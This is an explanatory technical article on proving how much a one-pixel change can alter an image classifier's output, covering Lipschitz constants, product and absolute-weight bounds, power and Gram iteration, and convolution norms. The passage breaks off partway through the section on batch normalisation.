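# How much one pixel can change an image classifier's output: exact values and Lipschitz bounds

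## What it means to ask how much one pixel matters

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Changing one pixel usually changes these probabilities very little. The size of the change between any two given pictures is easy to find by running the program on both. Proving a limit on the change that holds for every possible picture is much harder. In 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of the AI company Anthropic, offered $1,000 on the forum LessWrong to anyone who could prove such a limit in one small case.

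The case concerned an EfficientNet with at least 99% accuracy on MNIST. EfficientNets are a family of image classifiers that Google researchers introduced in 2019, and MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The question was the largest amount by which the network's probability for any class can change when two images differ only in the least significant bit of one pixel, the smallest change the file format allows. Entrants had until the end of 2022 to prove an answer.

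They could not run the model as part of the proof, or do anything equivalent, such as concolic execution (running a program on concrete inputs while also tracking them as algebraic symbols). They could train their own network or even write its weights by hand, as long as it kept a standard EfficientNet architecture and reached the required accuracy. Hatfield-Dodds offered bonus points for proving more of the "sensitivity curve". He added in the replies that the proof had to be checkable and hold for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. After some dispute over which answers should count, half the prize was offered for any non-trivial bound. One reader proposed to win by building a network whose sensitivity to that last bit is exactly zero.

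The problem is easier than it looks because entrants can choose the weights and need only one accurate network that is simple to reason about. Someone verifying a network already in use has to work with the weights it has.

Hatfield-Dodds made the offer in a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a group chat from September 2021. There, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for running AI systems only under proven limits on their behaviour. Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that anyone could prove a theorem about enormous arrays of floating-point numbers that would bear on safety. Hatfield-Dodds was even more doubtful and put forward the pixel problem as a far easier one that would still defeat the theorem provers.

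### From pixels to probabilities

MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a pixel has 256 levels. Software usually divides these values by 255 before passing the image to the network, so they run from 0 to 1 and one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Flipping the least significant bit moves an even level up by one or an odd level down by one. It can change 126 to 127 or 128 to 129, but not 127 to 128, because those two differ in all eight binary digits. A limit on the effect of every one-level change therefore covers every change the prize question allows, as well as others such as 127 to 128.

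The network takes an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and passes it through a series of layers. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the usual layer as a linear step followed by an activation function. The linear step multiplies the input z by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, giving Wz + b. Each row of W contains the weights that one unit of the layer applies to its inputs before summing them. The activation function is nonlinear. The simplest common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). EfficientNets use swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

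A network small enough to work out by hand has two pixels, two ReLU units and one logit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The image determines which units are on and what effect each pixel has. The table gives the rate at which the logit changes with each pixel.

| Units on | Images | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ < x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ < x₂ | 3 | 3 |
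| Second only | x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −2 | 2 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns give partial derivatives, which are rates of change with respect to one pixel while the other stays fixed. The list of all partial derivatives of one output is its gradient, so the gradient here is (1, 5) when both units are on. A real classifier has several outputs, and stacking their gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix. For ten digits and 784 pixels, the Jacobian has 10 rows and 784 columns.

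### Exact or bounded, global or local

The question "How much can one pixel matter?" has several answers, even for this toy example. Over all images, the exact maximum slope is 5, reached when both units are on and pixel 2 changes. For example, moving pixel 2 from level 100 to level 101 while pixel 1 is at level 200 shifts the logit by exactly 5/255, about 0.02, and no other one-level change shifts it by more. Near the image (0.2, 0.5), neither unit is on. The logit stays constant as long as both pixels remain within 0.1 of those values, so the exact local maximum is zero.

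An upper bound is a number that the true maximum cannot exceed, and it often takes much less computation to find than the maximum itself. For pixel 1, one could ignore which units are on and add the sizes of the two routes from pixel to logit, 3 and 2, to get 5. The true maximum is 3, because the two routes partly cancel when both units are on. The bound is sound, meaning that it is never below the true maximum, but it is loose.

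For a real classifier, the local question can be easy. Finding the largest effect of a last-bit change on one particular MNIST image only requires flipping each pixel's last bit in turn and running the network 784 times. The global question covers every image that the format can store, and there are 256 to the power 784 of them, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. Almost all of these images look like static, and 99% accuracy on pictures of digits gives no information about how the network behaves on them. Trying every image would be impossible even without the rule against running the model, and testing a handful is not enough because the worst image may be one that nobody tried.

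A probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can never change by more than 1. A bound on that change is therefore vacuous unless it is below 1.

### The Lipschitz constant

The standard tool for bounds of this kind is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write it as

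L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in a region X

where "sup" stands for the least number that none of these ratios exceeds. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers, and the norm above the line need not be the same as the one below it. If X contains all allowed images, L is the global constant. If X is a small neighbourhood of one image, L is a local constant, and it can only be smaller than the global one or equal to it. Many writers call any number that satisfies the inequality "a" Lipschitz constant. The distinction matters here, because the smallest such number is hard to compute and a larger one may be easy.

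For the probability of a single class, the size of the output change is its absolute value, so a one-level change in one pixel moves the probability by at most L/255. Since a probability can never change by more than 1, this bound is informative only if L is below 255. For a change from black to white, which is 255 levels, L would have to be below 1.

Flipping a bit changes a pixel by a finite amount, whereas derivatives describe infinitesimal changes, but derivatives still give a valid upper bound. As a pixel moves from one level to the next, the output changes by the accumulated slope along the way, which cannot exceed the steepest slope times the distance. However, L/255 need not be the exact answer to the prize question, even when L itself is exact, because the Lipschitz constant also covers images whose pixels lie between levels, which no file can contain. A very steep slope that lasts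 for a thousandth of a level would raise L a great deal but hardly affect the output difference between any real pair of images. In the toy network, L/255 equals the exact answer because the steepest region is wide enough to contain whole levels.

### Why the ℓ1 constant fits a grey pixel

It remains to choose the norm for the input. The usual candidates are the p-norms, which raise the size of each entry to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root:

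‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change. If only one grey pixel changes, by an amount t, only one entry of v is nonzero, so all these norms equal |t|. A Lipschitz constant for any of them therefore bounds the effect of changing one pixel.

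The constants differ, however. When many pixels change at once, the change is largest in the ℓ1 norm, so the denominator in the definition is largest and the constant is smallest.

Let M be the smallest number such that changing any one pixel by t, in any image, moves the output by at most M·|t|. Then M equals the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant, for ReLU networks as well as smooth ones. We can turn an image x into an image y by changing one pixel at a time. Every intermediate image is allowed, since each of its pixels comes from x or y. Changing pixel i moves the output by at most M·|xᵢ − yᵢ|, so all the changes together move it by at most M times the ℓ1 distance between x and y. The ℓ1 constant is therefore at most M. It is also at least M, because its definition includes pairs of images that differ in only one pixel.

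The same result has a form in terms of derivatives. For a smooth function with one output, Jordan and Dimakis give the rule that the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the gradient's dual norm. The dual norm of a gradient g is the most that g can change the output along any input change of size 1. If the input budget is an ℓ1 budget, the best way to spend it is to put all of it on the pixel with the largest partial derivative, so the dual of ℓ1 is the largest absolute entry. Hence

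ℓ1 Lipschitz constant = the largest |∂f/∂xᵢ| over all pixels i and all images x in the region

The input is measured with the ℓ1 norm, but the gradient is measured with the ℓ∞ norm. Because the prize question is about "some class", we use the largest absolute entry of the Jacobian, which covers all ten classes at once. The rule requires a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two images in the region stays inside it. Luo and colleagues note that this is a natural assumption for a network's inputs, and it holds for pixel values between 0 and 1.

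ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the rule still holds if one uses, at each kink, the limits of the derivatives at nearby smooth points and the weighted averages of those limits. An average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, so the maximum can be found from the smooth points alone. Software that computes derivatives automatically can still get them wrong at a kink. Their example is the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The PyTorch library takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 and therefore reports a slope of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis show that the chain rule gives correct values for almost every ReLU network, so such errors require special weights.

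Much of the literature, including the survey by Luo and colleagues, uses Euclidean length by default. The Euclidean constant is the largest Euclidean length of the gradient. It still gives a valid upper bound for one pixel, but it can overstate the effect, and does so more when the gradient is spread evenly over the image. The toy network's gradient (1, 5) has length √26, about 5.1, which is only slightly more than the ℓ1 constant of 5. For a function that averages all 784 pixels, each partial derivative is 1/784 while the gradient's length is 1/28, so the Euclidean constant overstates the effect of one pixel by a factor of 28. That is the worst case for an image of this size, since the length of a list of n numbers is at most √n times its largest absolute value, and √784 is 28. The ℓ∞ constant adds up the absolute values of all the partial derivatives and can be 784 times too large for one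 pixel. It suits an attacker who may alter every pixel slightly.

### Colour pixels

A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and "changing one pixel" may alter all of them. When more than one value changes, the size of the change depends on the p-norm used. If each value changes by one level, the size is 3/255 in the ℓ1 norm, about 1.73/255 in the ℓ2 norm and 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

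Suppose that at some image the partial derivatives for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Changing red alone by one level changes the output by about 0.5/255. Raising red and blue by one level and lowering green by one level changes it by about 1.0/255, because all three effects then have the same sign. So if each colour value may change by up to t, the right constant is the largest sum of a pixel's three absolute partial derivatives, over all pixels and images. This is also a Lipschitz constant, since the definition Jordan and Dimakis use allows any norm. The norm here takes the largest of the three changes within each pixel and adds these up over the pixels. The constant is at least the plain ℓ1 constant and at most three times as large. For a change to one bit in one colour value, the plain ℓ1 constant is again the right one.

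In the prize question, the EfficientNet takes colour images but MNIST's are grey. The usual remedy is to copy the grey value into all three colour channels. The three values then change together, and in the example their joint effect is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4 per unit of change. The smallest standard EfficientNet also takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, eight times as wide and as high as MNIST's. If one enlarges a digit by repeating pixels, each original pixel controls 64 positions in three channels, or 192 inputs. Changing the original pixel by t then changes the network's input by 192t in the ℓ1 norm but by only about 13.9t in Euclidean length, and the Lipschitz constant for either norm may give the better bound. To recover the simple case, one can count the copying and enlarging as a linear first layer of the network and measure the change at the original grey pixel.

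## Bounding the change from the weight matrices

One reply to the prize offer said that an upper bound is easy to find by ignoring the ReLUs and looking at the weight matrices. If "ignoring" means deleting the ReLUs and measuring the remaining network, this can give too small a number. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has slope 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Without the ReLUs it becomes x − x, which is always 0. The two terms cancel only if both units pass on their input, but in the real network at least one of them is always off.

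The toy network 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has the same problem. Removing its ReLUs leaves a linear function with slope 3 − 2 = 1 for pixel 1, but the network's true slope is 3 wherever only the first unit is on.

A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. Using only this fact about the ReLUs, one can bound each layer separately and multiply the results to get a valid bound for the whole network.

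### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose that a layer h has Lipschitz constant L_h and that the next layer, g, has Lipschitz constant L_g. For any two inputs x and y,

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_h · ‖x − y‖

The first step applies the definition of L_g to the two outputs of h, and the second applies the definition of L_h to x and y. So the two layers together have a constant of at most L_g · L_h. This composition rule extends to any number of layers, as long as we measure each layer's output with the same norm as the next layer's input.

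When we subtract the outputs of a linear step Wx + b for two inputs, b cancels:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y)

The exact constant of the linear step is therefore the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. This number is called the operator norm of W, written ‖W‖, and it is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

ReLU preserves the difference between two positive numbers, reduces the difference between two negative numbers to 0, and shrinks the difference between a positive and a negative number. When a layer applies ReLU to every entry of two lists of numbers, no entry of the difference between the lists can grow, so no p-norm of that difference can grow either. ReLU's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because positive numbers pass through unchanged. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*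 (2018) notes that this holds for every p.

For a network with K linear steps and ReLUs between them, the composition rule now gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues proposed this bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which drew attention to adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after a tiny, deliberately chosen change. They pointed out that although a small bound guarantees that tiny changes have small effects, a large bound does not show that a harmful tiny change exists.

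The product bound is global, meaning it covers every possible input, including "images" with pixel values of −50 or 3,000. It therefore doesn't use the fact that real pixels lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't depend on the biases b, so two networks with the same weights and different biases get the same bound, even if they behave very differently.

### Three operator norms

The value of ‖W‖ depends on the norm used to measure the vectors. Each column of W holds the weights applied to one input of the layer.

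With the ℓ1 norm, ‖W‖ is the largest column sum of W, where a column sum adds the absolute values of the column's entries. If only input j changes, by t, the outputs change by t times the entries of column j, so the ℓ1 size of the output change is |t| times that column sum. If the same total change is spread over several inputs, the ℓ1 size of the output change is at most |t| times a weighted average of their column sums, which cannot exceed the largest one.

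With the ℓ∞ norm, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. Here every input may change by up to t. An output changes most when every input changes by the full t, with signs chosen so that their effects on that output add up. The output then changes by t times the sum of the absolute values in its row.

With Euclidean length, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The largest is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

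Computing the column and row sums takes one pass through the matrix, so the time grows in proportion to the number of weights (*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, 2018). The spectral norm has no such simple formula and requires an iterative method.

### A network with two pixels

A second small network, again with two pixels between 0 and 1, is convenient for comparing the bounds:

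f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

The network's first weight matrix, W₁, has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and its second, W₂, is the single row (3, −2). The biases are −2 and 1.

For the ℓ1 norm, the columns of W₁ have absolute sums 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2, so ‖W₁‖ is 4. Each column of W₂ contains one number, so ‖W₂‖ is the larger absolute value, 3. The product bound is 4 × 3 = 12.

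Both rows of W₁ are multiples of (2, 1), so W₁ increases Euclidean length most in that direction. A vector of length 1 in that direction produces the outputs √5 and −√5, so the spectral norm of W₁ is the length of (√5, −√5), which is √10. W₂ has a single row, so its spectral norm is that row's length, √(9 + 4) = √13. The product of the two norms is √130, or about 11.4.

For ℓ∞, the largest row sums are 3 and 5, and the product is 15.

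All three numbers are valid bounds on the effect of one grey pixel, because a change to a single pixel has the same size in every p-norm, so one can compute several bounds and keep the smallest. Here the spectral bound is smaller than the ℓ1 bound, even though the exact ℓ1 constant of a function with one output is never larger than its exact Euclidean constant. This is possible because product bounds need not follow the order of the constants they bound.

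If the output is a single number, changing norms inside the network can give a better bound, as *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The operator norm of the first matrix measures its input in one norm and its output in another, and every later matrix uses the second norm for both input and output. This works because a single number has the same size in every norm.

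Changing one pixel changes the first layer's sums in proportion to one column of W₁, so the ℓ1 norm suits the one-pixel question well. Measuring the input with the ℓ1 norm and everything after it with Euclidean length makes the first factor the Euclidean length of the longest column, which is never more than the spectral norm. In the example, the longest column is (2, −2), with length √8, and the bound falls from √130 to √8 × √13 = √104, or about 10.2. With ℓ∞ in place of Euclidean length, the first factor is the largest absolute weight in W₁, which is 2, and the second is the row sum 5, so the bound is 10.

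Dividing by 255 turns each of these into a bound on the change that one grey level can cause.

| Norms | First layer | Second layer | Product bound | Change for one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 throughout | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.047 |
| Euclidean throughout | √10 | √13 | about 11.4 | 0.045 |
| ℓ∞ throughout | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.059 |
| ℓ1 for the input, then Euclidean | √8 | √13 | about 10.2 | 0.040 |
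| ℓ1 for the input, then ℓ∞ | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.039 |

These are changes in a logit, and turning them into changes in a probability also requires a bound for the softmax step.

The last weight matrix of a ten-class classifier has one row per class. A bound on the change in one class's logit can use that class's row in place of the whole matrix.

### Where the slack comes from

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, call the product bound the "trivial bound". They prove that for Euclidean length it is exact for a single layer with almost any square weight matrix, but can be arbitrarily loose once a second linear step follows. The looseness therefore comes from combining layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain that the bound for a whole network is exact only if the direction that each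 layer stretches most comes out of the ReLUs as exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend not to line up.

An extreme case from Kuang and colleagues has one unit in each of two layers:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

Because y is never negative, the second unit never receives a positive number and z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product bound is 1,000 × 1,000, or one million.

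Even without such cases, the bound can grow quickly with depth because the norms multiply. Ten layers with a norm of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would allow a change of one grey level in a pixel to shift a logit by up to about 4.

### Power iteration and the wrong side of the norm

The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction W stretches most, because the part of v along that direction grows relative to the rest. The current estimate of the norm is ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖. For an n × n matrix, each round takes on the order of n² operations, while computing the norm directly takes on the order of n³, according to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020).

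The spectral norm of W is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. Power iteration computes this ratio for one particular v, so its estimate never exceeds the true norm, and it is too low until v points exactly along the direction W stretches most. The estimate is therefore not a sound upper bound. There is also a small risk that the starting vector has no component along that direction. In exact arithmetic, the method then never finds it and converges to a smaller singular value.

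This matters little when a good approximation is enough. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* cites earlier work in which five rounds were accurate enough, and *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) uses 100 rounds for networks whose robustness it certifies. But an estimate that is 1% too low at each of ten layers makes the product almost 10% too low. The product may still exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the product bound is usually loose, but one can't prove that it does without knowing how loose the bound is.

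Murray (2026) observes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that certification needs an approximation that approaches the spectral norm from above. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) adopted Gram iteration for this reason in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The method uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. Starting with W, each round replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After n rounds, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times therefore gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. The bound tightens because each round increases the largest singular value relative to the others, until it accounts for nearly the whole Frobenius norm.

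A matrix with 10 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of exactly 10. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.51 | 13.45 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 11.34 |
| 2 | 9.71 | 10.46 |
| 3 | 9.79 | 10.11 |
| 4 | 9.85 | 10.01 |

Gram iteration gives a valid bound after every round, but each round multiplies two matrices, which takes much longer than multiplying a matrix by a vector.

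Tobler and colleagues wrote their program in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code, and proved that its result is never below the true norm. They tested it on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, trained to have a small product bound. With 11 or more rounds of Gram iteration, they could guarantee for 95.74% of the 10,000 test images that no change of Euclidean length up to 0.3 alters the predicted digit. An earlier program by Leino and colleagues, which uses power iteration, gave 95.76%. So stopping power iteration early seems to cause very little error for an ordinary network.

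The same earlier program gave false guarantees for a network that Tobler and colleagues had prepared. They took an MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer, which leaves the product of the norms essentially unchanged. But the program had a bug in the rescaling step of power iteration, so it returned norms that were far too low when the weights were very small. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were classified correctly and safe from any change of length up to 1.58. For 8,682 of those images, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that length that altered the prediction.

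### AutoLip

Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm, AutoLip, extends the product bound to the many networks that are not a simple chain of layers, such as those that add the output of one layer to that of another. Scaman and Virmaux credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound of this kind. They show that AutoLip gives exactly the product of the spectral norms when the network is a chain of linear steps with ReLUs between them.

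AutoLip works on the computation graph, the list of elementary operations that turn the input into the output. Deep-learning software already keeps this list to compute derivatives. The algorithm gives the input a Lipschitz constant of 1 and goes through the operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies the constant of every earlier result the operation uses by the largest possible derivative with respect to that result, then adds the products. The sum becomes the operation's constant, and the constant of the last operation is the bound.

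Scaman and Virmaux illustrate this with the function

f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω·sin(x)|

where ω is a fixed positive number. The term x/2 has constant 1/2. The function ln(1 + eᵘ) has a slope of at most 1, so the first half of the sum also has constant 1/2. In the second half, x/2 contributes 1/2 and ω·sin(x) contributes ω, and taking the absolute value adds nothing. The total is 1 + ω, which in this case is also the exact constant.

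Adding the Lipschitz constants of two branches always gives a valid bound for their sum, because the sum can change by no more than the two changes combined. But the bound doesn't account for cancellation between the branches. For x/2 − x/2, computed as two separate terms, the bound is 1, although the output is always 0.

AutoLip needs the operator norm of every linear step, which Scaman and Virmaux compute by power iteration. The matrix W of a convolution can be too large to write out, so they use automatic differentiation to get the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², where f is the linear step. This gradient is WᵀWx, the product that power iteration requires. The computed norms approach the true ones from below, so a sound version of AutoLip needs a method such as Gram iteration instead of power iteration.

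### Multiplying the absolute weights

The product bound reduces each matrix to a single number before combining the layers, which loses the information about which large weights actually meet. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, keep it by multiplying the matrices first and taking the norm last. To prevent weights of opposite sign from cancelling, they replace every weight by its absolute value. If |W| stands for the matrix of absolute weights, their bound is

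L ≤ ‖ |W_K| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| ‖

with either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ operator norm.

The proof sums over the routes from a pixel to the output, each of which passes through one unit in every hidden layer. A route contributes the product of its weights to the partial derivative for that pixel if all its units are on, and 0 otherwise. The partial derivative is the sum of these contributions, so its absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute values of the products over all routes. Multiplying the matrices of absolute weights gives this bound, which is 3 + 2 = 5 for pixel 1 of the earlier toy network.

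In the present example, |W₂| is (3, 2) and |W₁| has the rows (2, 1) and (2, 1). Their product is the row

(3·2 + 2·2, 3·1 + 2·1) = (10, 5)

The ℓ1 bound is the larger entry, 10, or about 0.039 for one grey level. The row also gives a separate bound for each pixel. For example, changing pixel 2 by one grey level can change the output by at most 5/255, or about 0.020. For a real classifier, the same calculation gives a map of 784 bounds for each class. Each map takes roughly as much computation as running the network once, if one starts from the class's row in the last matrix and works back towards the pixels.

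Pintore and Després prove that this bound never exceeds the product bound for the same norm, because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and replacing weights with their absolute values does not change the largest column sum or the largest row sum. It can change the spectral norm, however. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2, which rises to 2 when its entries are replaced with their absolute values. For Euclidean length, the method still gives a sound bound, but it can be worse than the plain product.

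The absolute-weight bound has another advantage, which concerns the scale of the weights. ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so one can multiply the weights and bias that feed a unit by c and divide the unit's outgoing weights by c without changing the function that the network computes. The product bound does change. If c is 1,000 for the first unit of the example, the network becomes

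f = 0.003·ReLU(2000x₁ + 1000x₂ − 2000) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

The first column now sums to 2,002 and the largest outgoing weight is 2, so the ℓ1 product bound rises from 12 to 4,004. The absolute-weight bound remains 10 because the factor of 1,000 cancels along every route. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large spectral product bound.

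Rescaling can also lower the product bound, and the result is still sound because the function is the same. Moving the outgoing weights 3 and 2 into the first layer turns the example into

f = ReLU(6x₁ + 3x₂ − 6) − ReLU(2 − 4x₁ − 2x₂)

The column sums are then 10 and 5, the outgoing weights have absolute value 1, and the ℓ1 product bound drops to 10. Kuang and colleagues searched for good scales on a three-layer MNIST network of width 100. The search reduced the spectral product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

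For the two-pixel network, a bound that depends only on the weights cannot be below 10, because it must hold for any biases. With biases of 0 and 3 instead of −2 and 1, the function would be 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(3 − 2x₁ − x₂). Both units would be on for every image with pixel values strictly between 0 and 1, and the slope for pixel 1 would be 6 + 4 = 10. A tighter bound has to use the actual biases. With those biases, the two units are never on together, and the maximum slope is 6.

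## Bounding the other layers of an image classifier

The product bound requires a Lipschitz constant for every layer, and so far we have covered only dense matrices and ReLUs. Image classifiers also contain convolutions, normalisation and skip connections, and EfficientNets add smooth activations and layers that multiply features together. Most of these have a simple constant, but the multiplying layers have a finite one only because pixel values are bounded.

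### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over the image and at each position outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020) points out that convolutions, dense layers and normalisation layers all have the form Ax + b, where A is a matrix. For a convolution of a row of three pixels with the kernel (−1, 2, −1), with zeros assumed beyond both ends, A has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2).

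For real images, the matrix is very large. The first convolution of EfficientNet-B0, the smallest standard EfficientNet, has 864 weights, but its matrix has about 60 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

The ℓ1 norm can be computed without the matrix. Each kernel weight for a pixel's channel multiplies that pixel at most once, so it is enough to add up the absolute weights for each input channel and take the largest sum. In the example this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

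The spectral norm takes more work to compute. The fast methods assume that the image wraps around, so that the first pixel follows the last. A convolution then turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency. If there are several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

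According to *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025), working on the full matrix takes on the order of n⁶c³ operations for an n × n image with c channels in and out. The fast Fourier transform reduces this to n²c²(c + log n). The paper's method computes each frequency's matrix directly from the kernel and takes n²c³. For a 32 × 32 image, that is about a millionth of the operations the full matrix needs, but it improves little on the Fourier transform when there are many channels, because c is then much larger than log n.

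Most classifiers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. For the three-pixel row, the norm is 3 with wrap-around and 2 + √2, or about 3.41, with zero padding, so the wrap-around norm is too small to bound the zero-padded one. One remedy is to add a blank pixel to the row before wrapping. The kernel then can't reach from one end of the original row to the other, so the zero-padded matrix is a submatrix of the larger wrap-around matrix and its norm can't be greater. In this example, the blank pixel makes the row four pixels long and raises the wrap-around norm to 4, which is above 3.41.

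In experiments in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), the gap between the two norms grew with the kernel size and shrank as the image got larger. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen account for this gap in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) by running Gram iteration on each frequency's matrix and multiplying the result by a correction factor slightly larger than 1. The factor is about 1.04 for a 3 × 3 kernel, a 32 × 32 image and the third matrix in the iteration. Another version of their method repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself and needs no Fourier transform. In their tests on random kernels, power iteration could still be well below the true norm after 100 rounds. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses an upper bound from this line of work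 in a training method that is guaranteed to converge only if the norm starts at 1 or less.

These methods need more computation for larger images. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, avoid this with a bound that depends only on the kernel. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and find the largest value it can produce when combined with four unit vectors, one for each dimension. Multiplying this value by √(hw), for a kernel of height h and width w, gives an upper bound on the layer's norm. The bound is at most √(hw) times the true norm, or 3 times for a 3 × 3 kernel. On the convolutions of ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier, it was between 1 and 1.8 times the true norm.

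The theorem is sound, but the computed value may be lower than the true bound. The algorithm is a form of power iteration, so it too approaches the largest value from below, and it can get stuck before reaching it. Grishina and colleagues advise running it several times. An older bound by Singla and Feizi rearranges the kernel into four ordinary matrices and uses the smallest of their norms. It was up to 3.5 times too large on ResNet18, but Gram iteration can compute it soundly.

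Some convolutions have a stride of 2, so they compute an output only at every second position in each direction. These outputs are a subset of those the same convolution would compute with stride 1, so the norm for stride 1 is still a valid bound. The Gram method therefore still gives a valid bound for these layers, although *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for covering only stride 1. Ignoring the stride can give a poor bound, however. ResNet18's first layer has stride 2 and a norm of 8.2. The Singla–Feizi bound, which ignores the stride, gives 28.9, while a version of the kernel bound that accounts for it gives 14.9.

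EfficientNets need little of this machinery, because all their convolutions after the first layer are either 1 × 1 or depthwise, and both kinds are easy to bound. A 1 × 1 convolution applies the same dense matrix at every pixel, so its norm is the norm of that matrix. Any method for dense layers can bound it, including Murray's version of Gram iteration, which runs in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks its own rounding errors. A depthwise convolution processes each channel separately, and its spectral norm is at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any channel's kernel.

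A suitable layer design can make the norm even easier to find. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) describes layers that store the strength of each frequency as a parameter. In the simplest case, the exact spectral norm is the largest absolute value among these parameters.

### Batch normalisation and pooling

Batch normalisation rescales each channel. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time these are fixed numbers, and the layer computes

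y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

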